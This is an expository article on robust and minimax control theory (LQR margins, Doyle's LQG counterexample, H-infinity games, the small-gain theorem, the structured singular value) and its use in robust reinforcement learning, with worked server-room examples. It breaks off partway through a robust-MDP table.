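# Minimax and robust control, and their links to risk-averse and robust reinforcement learning

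## How a controller depends on its model

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs controllers to work even when the real system differs from the model used in the design. The name came into use in the 1980s, though engineers had faced the problem at least since Harold Black's feedback amplifier of 1927. The usual method, called minimax, is to specify which errors the model might contain and then choose the controller whose worst cost over those errors is smallest. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of earlier actions, has adopted this method. A related approach, risk-averse reinforcement learning, gives bad outcomes extra weight without specifying a worst case. Both approaches address the difficulty of designing a controller from a description of the system that is never quite right.

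Control engineers call the system that a controller acts on the plant. It may be an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a simulated robot. At each time step the plant has a state, meaning the numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures) that matter for what happens next. The controller applies an action, the surroundings add a disturbance, and the state changes. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, write this as

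x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

where x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance and f the rule by which the plant moves. A designer almost never has f itself. What the designer has is a nominal model, a single approximation to f that comes from physics, from data or from a mixture of the two. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, uses "nominal control" for designing as if that approximation were exactly right; the older term is certainty equivalence.

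In open-loop control, the controller follows a list of actions fixed in advance. Most controllers use feedback instead. They observe the current state before each action, so they can correct earlier errors at the next step. Because of feedback, a mediocre model is often good enough, but a correction of the wrong size or at the wrong moment can make the error grow. A loop of plant and controller is stable if the state stays near its target and returns there after a disturbance.

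A policy is the rule that picks the action. The cost of each step measures how far the state is from where it should be and how much effort the action took. Reinforcement learning uses different terms for most of these ideas. The pairs below follow *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) and a similar list in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

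| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| plant, system | environment | what the controller acts on |
| controller | agent, policy | what picks the action |
| control input u | action a | what the controller does at each step |
| cost | reward with the sign reversed | the score for one step |
| cost-to-go | value function with the sign reversed | total future cost from a given state |
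| dynamics f plus a disturbance | transition probabilities p | how the next state arises |

The terms in the last row differ in more than name. Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process, in which the next state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. The disturbance has no separate symbol there and is included in those probabilities. Control engineers represent it separately, which makes it natural to ask how large it can get. Vernade and colleagues attribute the two fields' habits to the settings in which they developed. Reinforcement learning researchers worked in simulators, where a policy can fail millions of times without harm, so they sought the best attainable score. Control engineers worked on physical plants and put stability ahead of optimality.

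### A plant with one number

A single room of computer servers is enough to show how a controller can depend on its model. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target temperature, u the heat that the cooling system adds (negative when it cools), and w the random change in heat from the servers. The nominal model is

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

and each step costs x² + u², so that both a wrong temperature and heavy use of the cooling count against the controller. The disturbances w are independent, with mean zero and variance 1.

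This is an instance of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic and the controller measures the state exactly. If the controller has to estimate the state from measurements with Gaussian noise, the problem becomes linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. Recht treats LQR as the simplest nontrivial control problem, and defends the quadratic cost by arguing that designers choose their costs anyway and may as well choose ones that give problems they can solve.

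The solution works backwards from the future. Leave out the noise for a moment and suppose that the lowest possible total cost from state x onwards is p x², for some number p still to be found. The best action now has to balance this step's cost against the cost of wherever it leads:

p x² = min over u of [ x² + u² + p (x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + p(x + u) = 0, so u = −k x with k = p/(1 + p). Putting that action back in leaves p = 1 + p/(1 + p), which simplifies to

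p² = p + 1

The positive root is p = 1.618, the golden ratio, and k = 1/p = 0.618. The equation for p is the one-dimensional Riccati equation. One can also reach this root by working backward from the last step, with p taking the values 1, 3/2, 8/5, 21/13 and so on, which are ratios of Fibonacci numbers. McCausland's *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* derives the best inputs for this same plant in that form.

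Bringing the noise back adds the constant p to the expected cost of every step, whatever the action, so the best controller is still u = −0.618 x, and its average cost is 1.618 per step. Recht points out that in LQR generally, noise raises the expected cost but does not change which action is best. A designer who minimises expected cost therefore has no reason to make the controller more cautious when there is more noise.

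With the controller, the room follows x(t+1) = 0.382 x(t) + w(t). Each disturbance shrinks to 38% of its size in one step and to 15% in two. Without control, the disturbances would accumulate and the spread of temperatures would keep growing without limit.

### How a plant departs from its model

The model's coefficient of x may be wrong. For example, if warm servers give off more heat than the designer assumed, the room really follows x(t+1) = (1 + d) x(t) + u(t) + w(t), while the controller still uses k = 0.618. The loop multiplies the state by 1 + d − k at every step and is stable only if that factor lies strictly between −1 and 1. This means d must lie strictly between k − 2 = −1.382 and k = 0.618. The upper limit is the one that matters here. It is a stability margin, which is how far a stated property of the plant can move before the loop becomes unstable. The average cost at each step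 is (1 + k²) / (1 − (1 + d − k)²).

| Error d | Factor on x at each step | Average cost with k = 0.618 | Lowest average cost had the designer known d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 2.58 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 6.22 | 2.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 38.7 | 2.90 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | grows without limit | 3.20 |

With about half the margin used up, the controller's cost is only 20% higher than the best controller's. Close to the edge, it rises steeply. Someone watching the running cost of this room would therefore get little warning until the error was already large. The last column shows that when d = 0.7, a controller with the right d would control the room for about twice the original cost, so the steep rise comes from using the wrong d, not from the plant itself.

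Recht uses a larger version of the same example, in which three heat sources in a data centre each warm up by 1% a step if left alone and pass some heat to their neighbours. A model estimated from data may multiply one source's temperature by slightly less than 1 at each step, when the true coefficient is slightly more than 1. The source then looks as if it would cool down by itself, and the resulting controller may put too little effort into cooling it. Model parameters are wrong in the same way when a robot arm lifts an object of unknown weight or when wear changes the friction in a joint.

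Disturbances from outside, by contrast, do not change the stability of the loop in the one-room example. Doubling the variance of w doubles the average cost, and a steady push of one degree per step, which the zero-mean model excludes, leaves the room 1.6 degrees too warm. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than sixty test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, separates external disturbances, such as wind or a person getting in the way, from shifts inside the robot, such as a torso that measures 0.5 where the model has 0.3. It also separates random disturbances from adversarial ones, which an opponent chooses to do the most damage.

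Missing dynamics are harder to anticipate, because every coefficient in the model is right but part of the plant is absent. If each cooling command takes effect two steps late, the room follows x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.618 x(t−2) + w(t), and 0.618 is exactly the gain at which stability fails. A single disturbance then makes the temperature oscillate indefinitely with a period of ten steps. With a delay of only one step, the loop stays stable, but the average cost rises from 1.62 to 3.62 per step. Vernade and colleagues give a more typical example, the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Their simple model treats each joint as an independent linear system and puts everything else, including the joints' effects on one another, into a disturbance term. They call the model useful if that term is small. But the term depends on how the robot moves, so a controller that moves the robot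 harder also changes the disturbance, whereas real wind would stay the same.

Corrupted observations change the controller's input without changing the plant. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the controller holds the room one degree below target. If the thermometer sticks at the target value, the controller gets no feedback and the temperature drifts. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists sensor failures and attackers who tamper with the sensor's signal as causes of corrupted observations.

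An action can also be altered before it reaches the plant. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define one version in which an adversary's action replaces the controller's with some fixed probability, and another in which an adversary adds a perturbation to the controller's action. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) concentrates on a milder case, a worn actuator that delivers a constant fraction of each command. It notes that delays and saturated actuators need a different treatment because they change the dynamics.

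The one-room controller tolerates the worn actuator very well. It stays stable if the cooling delivered is any positive fraction of the command, or up to 3.24 times the command. LQR controllers in general have a similar tolerance. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) give a guarantee for continuous-time plants. An LQR loop stays stable when the plant's response has a relative error δ, which can differ at each frequency, provided that the real part of δ is never below −0.5. The response can therefore fall to half its nominal strength or rise without limit. The guarantee assumes that the controller measures the whole state, but in practice, according to the notes, it measures only part of it, with noise. MIT's magnetic-levitation rig, for example, provides measurements of only two of its three state variables.

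There is some experimental support for treating the kinds of error separately. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that learned policies suffered more from disturbances to dynamics and observations than from disturbances to actions. This fits the example, although there is no common scale for comparing a 30% error in a parameter with a 30% error in an action. The effects of different errors also don't simply add up. The loop is stable if the room has d = 0.4 or if the cooling runs at half strength, but if both happen at once, the factor on x becomes 1.09 and the temperature runs away. For this reason, *Fuz-RL* (2026) tests its policies under errors in observation, action and dynamics separately and then together.

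### Three ways to judge a controller

So far the measure has been expected cost, with one model taken as given. Write C for the total cost that a policy π runs up. Expected cost is then

J(π) = E[C]

where the average runs over the random disturbances of the nominal model. Wang and Chapman call this the risk-neutral criterion and object that it ignores everything about the distribution of costs except its mean.

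Worst cost needs an uncertainty set U, the set of models or disturbances against which the designer wants a guarantee:

J(π) = max over m in U of E_m[C]

Here E_m is the average when m is the true model. If U contains only fixed disturbance sequences, with no probabilities, the average drops out and only the maximum remains. Minimax design picks the policy that minimizes this maximum. Wang and Chapman consider this criterion suitable when the designer can bound the disturbances with confidence, those bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use.

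Risk-weighted cost keeps a single model but lets high costs count for more. One common form is the entropic risk

J(π) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θ C)]

with a parameter θ above zero. As θ shrinks towards zero this becomes the expected cost, and as θ grows the largest costs take over. Another form, CVaR, averages only the worst fraction of outcomes.

Expected cost, worst-case cost and entropic risk can differ widely. A bet with a 90% chance of costing nothing and a 10% chance of costing 10 has an expected cost of 1, a worst-case cost of 10, and an entropic risk of about 5.5 when θ = 0.5.

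Changing the criterion can change which controller is best. Suppose that d in the server room can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and that the controller has the form u = −k x. Setting k = 0.618 gives the lowest expected cost under the nominal model, 1.62 per step, but its worst cost over the range is 6.22. Setting k = 1 gives the smallest worst cost, 2.67, but costs 2.00 when the nominal model is right. Whether the lower worst cost justifies the higher nominal cost depends on how likely an error near 0.5 is, which the worst-case criterion ignores.

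Three approaches to model error recur in the literature. The first is to fix an uncertainty set and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case cost over it, either by calculation or by adversarial training, in which a second learner disturbs the system to drive the cost up. The second is to penalise risk by replacing the expected cost with a criterion such as entropic risk or CVaR. The third is to keep the expected cost and work on the model instead, either by collecting data until the model is good enough or by domain randomisation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes domain randomisation as varying the parameters of the environment during training, so that the policy does well on average over many plants.

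## The case for worst-case design in control engineering

Control engineers turned to worst-case design after disappointing results with controllers that minimised expected cost. In the early 1970s the leading method for plants with several inputs and outputs was LQG, where the controller acts on an estimate of the state. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, their introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, recall two bad results from that period. In a classified design study, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader fighter acknowledged "certain theoretical weaknesses" and advised engineers to modify the design by common sense. Safonov and Fan blame both results on too little attention to stability margins. With the theory of the time, engineers could design stable and even optimal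 controllers if they had an accurate enough model, but they had little guidance if they didn't.

### An optimal controller with no margin

Theorists had some reason to trust optimal control, given the wide error tolerance of LQR controllers. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, trace this property to an inequality that Rudolf Kalman proved. Imagine cutting the loop at the plant's input and sending in a sine wave. A sine wave of the same frequency comes back, larger or smaller and shifted in time. A complex number L records both changes (with the sign reversed, since feedback opposes the error). The length of L is the change in size and its angle is the shift, which engineers call the phase. If L = −1, the wave returns exactly as it left and can circulate for ever, so the loop is at the edge of instability. Kalman's inequality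 for a plant with one input is

|1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency

so L always stays at least one unit away from −1. Multiplying L by a factor m can bring it to −1 only if L was −1/m to begin with, and for any m above one half that point lies inside the forbidden circle. This is where the LQR guarantee in the opening section comes from. Similar geometry gives a tolerance of 60 degrees of phase. P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, proved in 1975 that the gain tolerance holds even if every input channel changes at once. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the result to errors that vary with frequency and to some that are nonlinear and change over time.

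In 1978 John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, asked whether any such guarantee survives when the controller can't measure the whole state and relies on an estimator. He found that none does, and he needed a plant with only two state variables to show it:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and y is the only measurement, which contains noise v of intensity 1. The control acts with strength m, which the designer believes is 1. The designer minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means that the designer cares more about the state than about control effort.

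The optimal controller is u = −f (x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal estimator, a Kalman filter, runs a copy of the model and corrects both estimates by d times the gap between the measurement and its prediction, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop is stable if all four roots of a certain polynomial have negative real parts, which requires every coefficient of the polynomial to be positive. Only two of the coefficients contain m, and they give the conditions

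d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1) d f > 0

1 + (1 − m) d f > 0

If q = σ = 60, then √64 = 8, so d = f = 10 and d f = 100. The lower condition becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, or m < 1.01. The loop is therefore unstable if the control acts just over 1% more strongly than the designer assumed. The upper condition gives m > 0.92, and a full test of the roots tightens this to about 0.93. With the same weights and both states measured, the LQR controller would keep the loop stable for every m above 0.2.

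Raising q or σ shrinks the window further, and it can become arbitrarily small. Engineers had often raised these same settings because they believed this made a design less sensitive to error. The problem arises because the estimator predicts the effect of each control action using a model with m = 1. It attributes any discrepancy to disturbances and passes a wrong estimate to a high-gain controller.

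The example remains fragile even as q and σ shrink towards zero, when d and f both approach 4 and the upper limit on m is still only 1.0625. However, this fragility depends on the disturbance hitting both states equally. If the disturbance enters only through the control channel, a designer can recover nearly all of the LQR margin by designing the estimator for a very large disturbance. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise of this sort. LQG controllers can therefore be robust, but optimality doesn't guarantee it, so an engineer has to check each design. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) was harsher about LQR as well, describing its guaranteed margins as "of no practical value".

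The problem extended beyond LQG. Safonov and Fan report that studies at MIT in 1980 found vanishingly small robustness in the standard adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves while the plant runs. The word "robust" had entered the control vocabulary only four years earlier.

### How a bound on amplification gives tolerance of unknown dynamics

The solution was to include the designer's uncertainty in the design problem. Engineers split the controlled system into two parts, M and Δ. M contains the nominal model with its controller and is stable, while Δ contains whatever the model leaves out. M receives a signal q from Δ and sends back a signal p. The designer knows only that Δ is stable and can't amplify signals by more than some factor.

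To make "amplify" exact, define the energy of a signal as the sum of its squares over all time, and its size as the square root of that. The norm ‖M‖ is the largest ratio between the size of what comes out of M and the size of what goes in. For a stable linear system this is the H-infinity norm. If the system has one input and one output, it is also the largest factor by which the system can amplify a steady sine wave. The small-gain theorem then takes one line:

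if ‖M‖ × ‖Δ‖ < 1, the loop is stable.

Call the product r. A signal of size 1 that enters the loop has size at most r after one trip round, r² after two trips and so on, so the total can't exceed 1 + r + r² + ..., which is 1/(1 − r). Matni and Hsu write the proof as this geometric series in *A Whirlwind Tour of Robust Control*. The proof doesn't depend on what Δ contains, which could be a bending wing, a sticky valve or a delay. George Zames, one of the engineers behind the theorem, speculated in 1966 that coarse information about a system might be enough to judge its qualitative behaviour, and the theorem is a good example of this.

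Matni and Hsu also prove a converse by construction. If the designer allows every Δ with norm up to 1 and ‖M‖ is at least 1, then some Δ in that set destabilizes the loop. The small-gain methods of the 1960s gave a sufficient condition for stability. In Doyle's account, the contribution of the late 1970s was to identify the set of errors for which that condition is also necessary. Engineers could then judge how conservative a test was by comparing the set of errors it covers with the set they wanted to guard against.

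The server room from the opening section provides a check on the theorem. With the controller u = −k x, the room follows x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) + w(t). Let the model error be extra heat q that depends on the temperature in some unknown way. A steady q of one degree per step settles at a temperature of 1/k, and for k between 0 and 1 no other signal is amplified more. So ‖M‖ = 1/k, which is 1.618 for the LQR controller, and the loop stays stable for any Δ with a norm below 0.618. The direct calculation gave the same limit for a constant error d, but the theorem also covers racks whose extra heat depends on the last hour's temperatures or changes from day to day.

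Delays are a harder test. If the cooling acts one step late, the model error is q(t) = k (x(t) − x(t−1)). This is zero for a constant temperature and largest, at 2k = 1.24 times x, for a temperature that alternates at every step. Multiplying the norms gives 1.62 × 1.24 = 2.0, so the theorem does not guarantee stability. But M amplifies slow signals most, while the delay matters most for fast ones. The product of the two amplifications at any single frequency never exceeds 0.89, so the loop is stable. With a delay of two steps, this product reaches 1.24 and the test fails, and the loop is in fact at the edge of instability. Multiplying the norms alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

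### Zames's formulation

If low amplification makes a design tolerant of model error, a designer can look for the controller with the least amplification. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, posed the problem this way and introduced the H-infinity norm into control design. His first objection to LQG was that it requires the disturbance's power spectrum, when in many practical problems the engineer knows only a set of possible spectra. In audio equipment, his example, the disturbance is often one narrow band somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz, but a design that assumes a single broad-band noise is optimized for a disturbance spread over the whole range.

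He also had a technical reason for changing the norm. When one system feeds another, the amplification of the pair is at most the product of their amplifications. The average squared response that LQG minimises has no such simple rule, which makes it hard to trace the effect of a plant error around a loop. Zames and Francis (1983) repeat this argument in *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness* when they compare the two norms for uncertain plants.

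What Zames minimised was the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance on the output. For a plant P and a controller C in a simple loop,

S = 1 / (1 + P C)

and S = 0 would mean perfect rejection. The peak of S by itself is useless as a target. Every physical loop responds too weakly at very high frequencies to correct anything, so S approaches 1 there, and switching the controller off gives S = 1 everywhere. A designer who minimised the plain peak of S for a stable plant could do no better than no controller at all. Zames therefore gave S a weight that is large at the frequencies where disturbances matter, and minimised the peak of the weighted version.

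How much feedback can achieve depends on the plant. Some plants first move the wrong way, as an aircraft can lose a little height when the pilot pulls up. These plants have zeros in the right half of the complex plane, and no controller can reduce the weighted sensitivity below a limit set by those zeros. Zames showed that for a stable plant without such zeros, and with no uncertainty in the model, feedback can make the weighted sensitivity as small as the designer likes, though the trade-off between frequencies described by Bode's integral limits how useful this is. He then replaced the single plant with a ball of plants around the nominal one and showed that uncertainty reduces what feedback can achieve.

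An obvious objection to planning for the worst disturbance is that wind and sensor noise are not chosen to hit the frequency at which a controller is weakest. Doyle largely concedes this in his 1996 history. He writes that the main motive for H-infinity methods was tolerance of unknown dynamics, that worst-case disturbances were a lesser one, and that a single norm could specify both: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." Later work reduced the compromise. In a 1996 thesis, Fernando Paganini described white noise as the set of signals that pass statistical tests for whiteness. This let engineers ask for good average performance against noise and worst-case protection against model error in the same problem.

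### The game between controller and disturbance

The H-infinity problem turns into a game when one writes out what the bound requires. The designer picks an attenuation level γ and wants a controller for which, starting from x = 0,

sum of (x² + u²) ≤ γ² × sum of w²

for every disturbance of finite energy. Moving everything to one side gives a payoff of cost minus γ²w². The controller chooses u to make the payoff small and an imaginary opponent chooses w to make it large. Each unit of disturbance energy costs the opponent γ², so a small γ means a cheap attack and a stricter demand on the controller.

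The server room's game works backwards in the same way as LQR. Suppose that the value of the game from state x onwards is P x². Then

P x² = min over u, max over w of [ x² + u² − γ² w² + P (x + u + w)² ]

The opponent's side comes first. If P is smaller than γ², the bracket has a highest point in w, at w = P (x + u) / (γ² − P). If P is larger than γ², ever larger disturbances pay for themselves, the payoff has no upper limit and no controller can meet the bound. Putting the best w back in and minimising over u leaves

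P = 1 + P / (1 + (1 − 1/γ²) P), with k = P − 1

As γ goes to infinity, the term 1/γ² goes to zero and the equation becomes p² = p + 1, the LQR equation, whose positive solution is the golden ratio. For γ = 2 it becomes P² − P = 4/3, so P = 1.758 and k = 0.758. This controller cools harder than LQR, and its average cost under the nominal model is 3% higher.

Along the path of play with γ = 2, the opponent adds 0.19 degrees of heat for each degree by which the room is too warm. A room with the parameter error d = 0.19 would behave in exactly the same way. Because the worst disturbance has the same effect as a model error, a controller designed to handle one can also partly handle the other.

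As γ decreases, P rises and γ² falls until both equal 2 at γ = √2, where k = 1. No controller for this room can guarantee a smaller γ. The same gain had the smallest worst-case cost in the opening section, where d could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

| γ requested | Gain k | Amplification achieved | Guaranteed tolerance 1/γ | Largest constant d before instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.618 |
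| 2 | 0.758 | 1.66 | 0.50 | 0.758 |
| 1.5 | 0.932 | 1.47 | 0.67 | 0.932 |
| √2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

The amplification in the table is √(1 + k²)/k, and a steady disturbance to the room gets arbitrarily close to it if it lasts long enough. LQR achieves 1.90, so it already meets the bound γ = 2 even though it isn't designed to. The game's controller for γ = 2 achieves 1.66, which is better than required. Many controllers can satisfy the same bound, and the equation gives one of them.

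By the small-gain theorem, a controller that meets γ tolerates any Δ, acting on temperature and cooling effort together, with a norm up to 1/γ. At γ = 2 the guarantee is 0.50, but the room tolerates a constant d of up to 0.758. Part of the gap arises because the controller achieves 1.66, which would justify a guarantee of 0.60. The rest arises because the guarantee also covers errors in the cooling, which a test of d alone leaves out. The loop reaches the edge of instability when the room's coefficient is 0.48 too high and the cooling is 37% too weak, and the combined size of those two errors is 0.60. The 0.60 guarantee is therefore tight for the set of errors it covers, and is conservative only if the cooling is certain to work as modelled.

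The room example also shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. With k = 1, a delay of one step gives x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1), which oscillates forever, whereas the LQR controller is stable with the same delay. With k = 0.758, a delay of two steps makes the oscillations grow. The design that limits amplification most strictly is therefore the least tolerant of delay. This does not contradict the guarantee, because late cooling can differ from the intended cooling by twice its size, far more than the 1/γ that the design covers. To guard against delays, an engineer has to include them in the uncertainty set.

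For plants with many states and incomplete measurements, the solution took most of the 1980s. A 1984 method solved the general problem in principle, but it needed a series of Riccati equations of growing dimension and tended to produce very complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) reduced the work to two Riccati equations and a controller with no more states than the plant, counting the weights as part of the plant. One equation handles control, as in the room example, and the other handles estimation. A controller that meets γ exists exactly when both equations have suitable positive solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the product of those solutions is below γ². The eigenvalue condition is needed because control and estimation can each be feasible alone but not together. LQG has no such condition,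 so the designer can solve for the estimator and the controller separately.

Designers use the equations to test whether a given γ is attainable, so they have to search for the smallest one. As γ grows, the controller approaches the LQG one. Engineers quickly adopted the result, and the IEEE Control Systems Society gave the paper its outstanding-paper award in 1990.

The game formulation is older than the name H-infinity. Safonov and Fan credit Medanic with applying game theory to uncertainty-tolerant control in 1967, and Mageirou and Ho with an optimal small-gain theory in 1977 that others rediscovered ten years later. In a 1991 book, Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard derived H-infinity control from the game. The game still makes sense when the plant is nonlinear or the time horizon is short, where frequency responses don't help. Whittle's control with an exponential cost is also closely related.

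### Why the structure of the error matters

A bound on the size of Δ treats all errors of that size as equally possible, including errors that no physical fault could produce. The opposite mistake is to test each loop of a controller with the others held at their nominal values. As an aircraft's speed and altitude change, its control surfaces all become more or less effective together, so a margin calculated for one surface at a time can be badly misleading. Rosenbrock and McMorran warned about simultaneous changes in 1971. According to Safonov and Fan, engineers kept designing one loop at a time, and in 1979 Doyle produced a simple example of what could go wrong.

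Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, illustrates the problem using a two-channel system represented by a 2 × 2 matrix T. Both eigenvalues of T are 1/2, but its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector, is about 250. One such matrix has the rows (0.5, 250) and (0, 0.5). If the only possible error is that both channels are wrong by the same factor δ, the loop fails when δ reaches 2. If the error can be any matrix Δ, the loop can fail when Δ has a size of only 0.004. This happens when 0.004 of the first channel's output leaks into the second channel's input, because T multiplies the leak by 250 and returns it to the first channel at full strength.

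The tolerance is therefore 2 or 0.004, depending on whether such a leak can occur, and the engineer must know the plant to tell which applies. The tolerance is still 2 if the two channels have separate errors but can't leak into each other. An engineer who used the unstructured test on a plant without leaks would reject a good controller, or give up performance to guard against a leak that can't occur. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, notes that this waste can be arbitrarily large, and that a single bound on a single Δ is rarely adequate in practice.

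The structured singular value, written μ, is the tool that he and others developed for the cases in between. The designer first writes Δ as a set of blocks, one for each source of error, with zeros wherever no interaction is possible. Then

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with that structure for which det(I − M Δ) = 0)

and μ is zero if no such Δ exists. The determinant reaches zero when a signal can circulate in the loop without any input. A large μ means that a small error is enough. For dynamic systems, one calculates μ at each frequency and takes the peak. Safonov had introduced essentially the same quantity upside down in 1980, as a margin in which larger is better.

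Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, prove that μ lies between the largest absolute value of M's eigenvalues and M's largest singular value. These two limits correspond to the two extreme structures in Recht's example, and the gap between them can be very large. Hemati (2022), in *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty*, points out that calculating μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows. In practice, engineers calculate an upper and a lower bound on μ.

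The upper bound comes from a change of units. If Recht's two channels have separate errors and no leaks, expressing the first channel's signals in units a thousand times larger turns the entry 250 into 0.25. Each error affects only its own channel, so the change of units doesn't alter the error's size or the true tolerance. But the largest singular value drops from 250 to 0.64, which proves a tolerance of at least 1.56. Still larger units bring the proven tolerance arbitrarily close to 2. Finding the best units is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck at a poor answer.

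In his 1985 paper, Doyle reports that the bound is exact for up to three separate ordinary complex blocks. For more blocks, extensive numerical trials had never found a gap above about 15%. The bound is less accurate for real parameters such as masses. The simplest bounds treat these parameters as if they could also shift the phase of a signal, and even with Doyle's refinements the bound could be far too pessimistic when there were two or more of them. Researchers are still working to reduce this kind of pessimism. Woolcock and Schmid (2024), in *Phase Robustness Analysis for Structured Perturbations in MIMO LTI Systems*, add information about phase to an analysis that otherwise uses only the size of each error.

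Matni and Hsu illustrate the finished tool with an example from the documentation of MATLAB, the engineering software. A controller moves two frictionless carts joined by a spring, and the engineer knows both masses and the spring's stiffness only to within 20%. The software calculates that the loop tolerates 288% of this uncertainty. It also finds a combination at 289% that destabilises the loop, with both masses 58% below their nominal values and the spring 58% stiffer. These bounds nearly meet, so the engineer knows the margin almost exactly. The analysis also identifies light carts with a stiff spring as the bad case, and shows that the margin is about four times as sensitive to either mass as to the spring. NASA teaches the same calculation to its engineers.

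The carts' loop is stable throughout the 20% range, but it might still perform badly there. To rule that out, Doyle and two colleagues had proposed in 1982 adding one more block to Δ, a fictitious error that feeds the controller's performance error back in as a disturbance. If the loop stays stable with every combination of the real errors and the fictitious one, amplification stays below the chosen limit for all the real errors. Doyle's 1985 paper calls the resulting theorem "the real payoff" of μ. The theorem depends on measuring performance by the H-infinity norm, which is another reason the founders accepted worst-case disturbances that they didn't quite believe in.

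Designing a controller to minimise μ is harder than checking a given controller. The usual method alternates between solving an H-infinity problem for the controller with the units fixed and finding the best units with the controller fixed. Neither step can worsen the bound, but the method may stop at a controller that isn't the best one, as Doyle noted in 1985. In 1993, Packard and Doyle still had no convex method for choosing the controller and units together.

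Almost all of this mathematics is for linear plants. Recht argues that engineers with nonlinear plants should still heed the warning, because a weakness that appears in the simple linear case is unlikely to vanish in a harder one. But in another post, on the fragility of optimal control, he writes that "real robustness gets added in with engineering expertise rather than mathematical rigor", through years of simulation and pilot programmes.

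## The case for worst-case training in reinforcement learning

Roboticists train most policies in a simulator because training on the real machine is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A simulator is a nominal model, and a policy trained in it for millions of steps can come to depend on its errors. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an early attempt to apply H-infinity control to reinforcement learning, Morimoto and Doya warn that modelling errors can give results "sometimes worse than with no model at all". Reinforcement learning adopted the worst-case approach from control engineering in two ways. Operations researchers added an uncertainty set to the MDP and solved the resulting game exactly, for problems small enough to list every state. Roboticists trained a second learner to play the opponent inside the simulator.

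### Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities

The transition probabilities of an MDP usually come from counting past transitions, and small counts give poor estimates. In 1973 Satia and Lave let the probabilities lie anywhere in a polytope, a region with flat sides. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, objects that they and their successors never said how to build this region, and that solving their version took at least ten times the work of solving an ordinary MDP. Nilim and El Ghaoui solved both problems at about the same time as Iyengar, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They published the full account as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), named after robust control, the field the idea came from.

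An ordinary MDP, like LQR, has a solution that works backwards from the future. If V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state s′ onwards, then

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the cost of this step and the sum runs over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. The robust Bellman equation hands the probabilities to an opponent, whom the literature calls nature:

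V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. If the process never ends, a discount factor below 1 multiplies the second term so that the total stays finite.

A coarse version of the server room, with only two states, is enough to try this by hand. The room is either normal or hot. Suppose that the cost from the next step onwards is 2 if the room is then normal and 12 if it is hot. From the normal state, the controller can cool lightly at a cost of 1 or heavily at a cost of 2.5. The engineer has tried light cooling 20 times, and the room became hot twice. Heavy cooling has a longer record, with 20 hot outcomes in 400 trials. If p is the chance that the room becomes hot, the expected cost of an action is

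c + 2(1 − p) + 12p = c + 2 + 10p

The uncertainty set contains every p that a standard 95% likelihood test does not rule out. These values range from 0.02 to 0.28 for light cooling and from 0.03 to 0.07 for heavy cooling. More heat is always worse here, so the worst case is the top of each range.

| Action | Cost now | Estimated p | Expected cost | Largest p in the set | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
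| Light cooling | 1 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 5.8 |
| Heavy cooling | 2.5 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.07 | 5.2 |

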